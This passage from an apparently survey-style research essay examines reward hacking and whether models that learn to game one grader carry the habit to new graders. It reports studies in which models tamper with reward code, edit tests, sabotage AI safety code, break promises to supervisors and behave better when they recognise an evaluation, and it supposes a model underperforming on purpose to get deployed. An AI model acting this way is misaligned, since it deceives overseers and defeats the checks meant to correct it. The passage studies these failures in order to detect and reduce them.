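The penalties raised the peak and cut the later decline by more than half in both tasks. Training never reset the policy, but it penalized each habit soon after it appeared, before it could become dominant. Near the end of training, about half of the advantage in counselling came from one of MindEval's five categories, which marks down repeated phrases and formulaic replies. The penalties targeted those same faults, so the totals overstate the overall improvement in counselling, although the other four categories improved too.

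Very frequent replacement can also fail. In *CoRe*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a video generator with 1.3 billion parameters and updated its reward model on the generator's current videos before every training step. A score for how much the videos moved rose from 68 to 84, then collapsed to 17 by step 450. With slower learning, it still fell to 19 by step 750. Su and colleagues then changed the generator's objective while still updating the reward model. The generator now gained nothing more from the reward model once its video scored as well as a matching real one, and it lost reward if its videos' features differed too much from those of real videos. With these changes, the movement score was 87 at step 600, but the earlier run with slower learning may not have collapsed by then either.

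In this case, the limit on how strongly the generator could optimize for the metric mattered more than how often the metric changed. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that a policy and a reward model that keep adapting to each other may settle into a form of gaming that is harder to notice.

The basic pattern from the small-model result seems to carry over to larger systems, since a policy 85 times as large as the one Wolf and colleagues trained also overoptimised a retrained reward model. Gao and colleagues had found earlier that policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance. The advice to pool feedback and restart the policy has weaker support at scale, because neither Baldo and colleagues nor Su and colleagues compared those choices.

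Real training also lacks a gold model. Gao and colleagues point out that human raters sometimes prefer behavior that only appears to do what they want. For example, a robot hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. New feedback from the same raters would repeat that error, and a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would still reward such behavior.

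## Whether a model that games one grader also games the next

Training on a score that is easy to game may teach a model a trick that raises only that score. It may also teach the model a general habit of working out what the grader rewards and supplying it. The grader is whatever produces the score, such as a set of tests, a reward model or another AI system. The model keeps this habit when the metric is replaced, even though the trick no longer works. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* calls the habit "portable proxy optimization".

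### Two models with the same score

Suppose two models each attempt 100 programming tasks, and the metric is the number of programs that pass published tests. Both solve 60 tasks properly. On another 30, both write programs that produce only the answers the tests check for, so both score 90.

The developer then replaces the tests with an AI reviewer that reads each program and rejects these special-purpose ones. The first model has no other trick, so it scores 60, which is accurate. The second model drops the old trick, finds that confident explanations persuade the reviewer, and gets 25 faulty programs accepted. It scores 85, and the old scores could not have predicted this difference between the models.

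If the reviewer had no weakness, both models would score 60. A habit of pleasing the grader is harmless, and therefore hard to detect, as long as the grader rewards only good work.

The two models have to be compared before either trains on the reviewer's scores. After that, the first model might learn a new trick from scratch, so its gaming would no longer show whether anything had carried over. The useful experiments therefore train a model on some tasks and test it on held-out tasks.

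### Gaming on held-out tasks

An early experiment of this kind was *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic. They trained a model on a sequence of tasks that invited increasingly serious gaming, from agreeing with a user's political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then tested it on a task it had not been trained on, which gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. The model changed that code in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%), whereas a model trained only to be helpful never did so in 100,000 trials. Training the model to stop gaming the early tasks made the tampering rarer but did not eliminate it.

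In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to imitate examples instead of rewarding them. The examples were more than a thousand answers that gamed the scoring of small, harmless tasks, such as writing a poem. The models then gamed other kinds of tasks. For instance, when they could choose their grader, they tended to choose a less knowledgeable one.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) reports that steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it writes, can reduce this kind of gaming. Adjustments derived from coding tasks also greatly reduced gaming on 309 written tasks from Taylor and colleagues' collection, none of which involved code. But the researchers had used 91 similar tasks to set the strength of the adjustments, and they made some of the adjustments specifically for the written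 tasks.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to game coding tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks used in Anthropic's real training, and it learned to game those tasks. They then tested it on tasks with other purposes. When asked to work on the code of an AI safety project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of trials.

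Telling the model during training that gaming was acceptable reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75–90%, even though the model went on gaming. This suggests that the effects of gaming depend partly on whether the model sees it as forbidden while learning to do it. Preventing the gaming also reduced the misbehaviour, as did safety training on a wider range of tasks. Sabotage differs from gaming a new grader, so the study is only indirect evidence on whether replacing a metric reduces gaming.

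### From a number puzzle to ordinary programming

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured transfer between graders more directly. The model was trained on a number puzzle in which, for example, it is given 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, and should answer 3 × 5 + 7. It writes its answer in one file, and the test that checks the answer is in another. Because the model can edit both files, it can pass by changing the puzzle or the test. The researchers checked every answer against the original puzzle, which gave them an exact audit measure.

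The researchers first trained eight models by reward alone, and only two learned to game the test. For the other six, they added a step before reward training, in which the models learned to copy about 15,600 solutions written by o4-mini, an OpenAI model. About 1.2% of these solutions gamed the test, though no one had asked o4-mini to do so. Several of the six then learned to game the test during reward training. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, ended up gaming 96% of the puzzles, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero.

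For the held-out test, Khalifa and colleagues used HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The models could see up to three tests for each problem but not the rest. Gaming now meant writing a program that gave the expected results on the visible tests without solving the problem. These are the rates among programs that passed the visible tests:

| Model | Before any of this training | After reward training on the puzzle |
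|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 38% |

A third model, Qwen3-8B, gamed 3% of HumanEval problems after copying the solutions and 17% after reward training. The models gamed HumanEval without further training on it, and most of them had learned a different form of gaming on the puzzle. Gaming rates on a harder set of programming problems followed a similar pattern but were lower.

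These rates could also rise if the puzzle training made the models worse at honest programming. Suppose a model solves 80 problems honestly and games 3, a rate of 3.6%. If it still gamed 3 but solved only 40 honestly, the rate would rise to 7%. To reach 38%, its honest solutions would have to fall to about 5. Another AI model decided which programs counted as gaming, and it agreed only moderately with human judges on some problems.

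Khalifa and colleagues also tried to reduce gaming in Qwen2.5-7B. Deducting reward whenever the model gamed the puzzle cut its gaming rate on HumanEval from 38% to as little as 15%, even though the penalty never applied to HumanEval. Stern instructions not to touch the tests stopped it from gaming the puzzle too, but the strictest version reduced honest solutions to zero.

Both tasks involve writing code, so the study doesn't show whether gaming carries over to other work. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that gaming carried over between less similar tasks. Training a model to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training a model on sycophancy raised its rate of gaming on coding tasks from 4.2% to 28.3%.

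### Models that reason about their graders

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some of that reasoning concerns the grader. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examined part of the reward training of its model o3, before any safety training. Over that period, o3 reasoned about scoring or monitoring more often, both on tests of ability and on tests of whether it behaves as intended. On the behaviour tests, the share of answers in which o3 remarked that its behaviour was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it had not trained on such tests. Longer reasoning does not explain the trend, because on one test o3 reasoned more about oversight without writing more overall.

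But a model can reason about the grader without gaming it. On one of the tests, this reasoning increased while the rate of bad behaviour was about the same at the end as at the start. OpenAI also ran some of the evaluations that Anthropic had used to detect wider misbehaviour and found no such misbehaviour, though successful gaming had been rare in this part of o3's training.

A model can also have a habit that does not appear in its written reasoning. On a test that tempted o3 to falsify records, the share of answers whose reasoning considered the grader fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the end of this training and o3's release, while bad behaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not tell whether the model had stopped considering the grader or had only stopped writing about it.

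Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore changed what a model believed about its grader and watched whether its behaviour followed. They used choices that have no right answer. Python, for example, has a one-line way of building a list and a longer way using a loop, and both work. The test has three steps:

1. Make two copies of the model.
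2. Train one copy on thousands of invented documents in which the grader prefers the one-line form and users prefer loops. Train the other copy on documents with these preferences reversed.
3. Give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often they use the one-line form.

If the first copy uses it in 90% of programs and the second in 20%, the gap is 70 points in the grader's favour. The documents describe what people and graders prefer but never show an AI system acting on those preferences, so the model has no behaviour to copy. It also matters that the users' preferences oppose the grader's, because in early trials without an opposing preference, models seemed to infer that whatever one authority liked, the others would like too.

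The researchers applied the test to two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained by reward on coding tasks until they gamed the tasks' tests. After that training, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points to 86 for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The tricks these models had learned did not appear in the documents, so the tricks alone cannot explain why the models became more responsive to a grader's taste in code.

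The same method revealed a change in o3 on a question of honesty. In one task the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then needed the tool to finish the job. The documents now set a grader that rewarded finishing the job against company leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
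|---|---|---|---|
| Early in reward training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in reward training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was the more honest of the two when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who switched to a metric that rewards honesty might therefore see a large improvement, but lose it wherever the model believed the grader rewarded something else.

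These results come from one training run of o3 and mostly from short programming tasks. The evidence that o3's preference for the grader grew was mixed on two of the four main coding tests. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in ways that nobody checked.

A small test of newer models suggests the same. In the forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line identifying it as part of a benchmark of AI behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 still exploited flaws in an ordinary coding task, so a low cheating rate on a recognisable test of honesty may be weak evidence about the rest of its work. The author did the research in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

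### Reasoning about training itself

Some models also reason about how their answers will affect later versions of themselves. Højmark and Newman (2026) describe cases of this in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. They found them at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, while reading transcripts of routine tests that did not mention training. GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that a bad action might be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later, and took this into account when deciding what to do.

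In the cases that Højmark and Newman describe, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. Their best guess is that this reasoning grew out of reasoning about graders during reward training, but they did not observe that training. GLM-5.3 did not do what would worry someone replacing a metric, which is to behave well under the new one to keep training from changing it, and then behave differently once training ends. The cases also do not show that GLM-5.3 would game a new metric more than other models.

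Even a model with a stable habit of gaming may be pursuing something other than the score. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that a model might pursue whatever gets its individual actions reinforced, or whatever gets it deployed. A model seeking deployment could score badly on purpose if it expected a high score to prevent its release.

### Imitation, similarity or disposition

There are three main explanations for why gaming carries over. The model may be imitating examples of gaming it has seen. The new task may resemble the old one closely enough for the same skills to work. Or training may have produced a stable disposition to serve the grader.

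Imitation clearly affects how a model games a grader. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, the model that had copied o4-mini's solutions gamed the puzzle almost entirely by altering the test, while a model that learned to game from reward alone changed the puzzle. But imitation cannot explain why the second model gamed at all, or why Qwen3-8B hardly gamed HumanEval until after its reward training.

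Coding tasks resemble one another, which may explain much of the transfer between them. Similarity is a weaker explanation for transfer between code and sycophancy. Yet *Adversarial Reward Auditing* also trained detectors to recognise gaming, and these transferred poorly between code and the other tasks, scoring 0.55 to 0.62 where 0.5 is chance. Between sycophancy and a preference for long answers, they scored 0.75 to 0.77. If all gaming came from a single disposition, one might expect a detector trained on one kind to recognise the others. The steering results suggest that coding and written tasks have more in common than this, so the evidence from inside the models is mixed.

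I think the results of Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues are the best evidence for a disposition to game graders, because the behaviour depended on a belief about the grader and the models had no examples to copy. But the disposition may be limited to coding, where these models had received heavy reward training. The researchers treat it as a property of a model on a given type of task.

A single experiment could separate the explanations. Researchers would take models that had learned to game coding tasks, some from examples and some from reward alone, along with models that had received equal training on tasks they could not game. They would then set a very different task, such as summarising reports, where exploiting the grader's weakness would require behaviour that none of the models had seen. Before training on the new task, the researchers would teach two copies of each model opposite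 beliefs about what this grader rewards.

| Explanation | Gaming on the new task | Effect of reversing the belief about the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The old form or none | Little |
| Similarity | Little, and more on tasks closer to coding | Large only on tasks close to coding |
| Disposition | A new form that suits the new grader | Large on every task |

Whether gaming carries over to a new grader would affect what a developer has to replace along with the metric. Restarting a policy from an earlier version helped in the experiments with retrained reward models, but it removes only what the policy learned after that point. In Khalifa and colleagues' study, the model picked up the tendency to game from solutions it copied before reward training began, so a restart from just after the copying step would have kept that tendency. When the researchers removed the gamed solutions before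 the model copied them, gaming stayed near zero throughout reward training, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, more than under any other remedy they tried.
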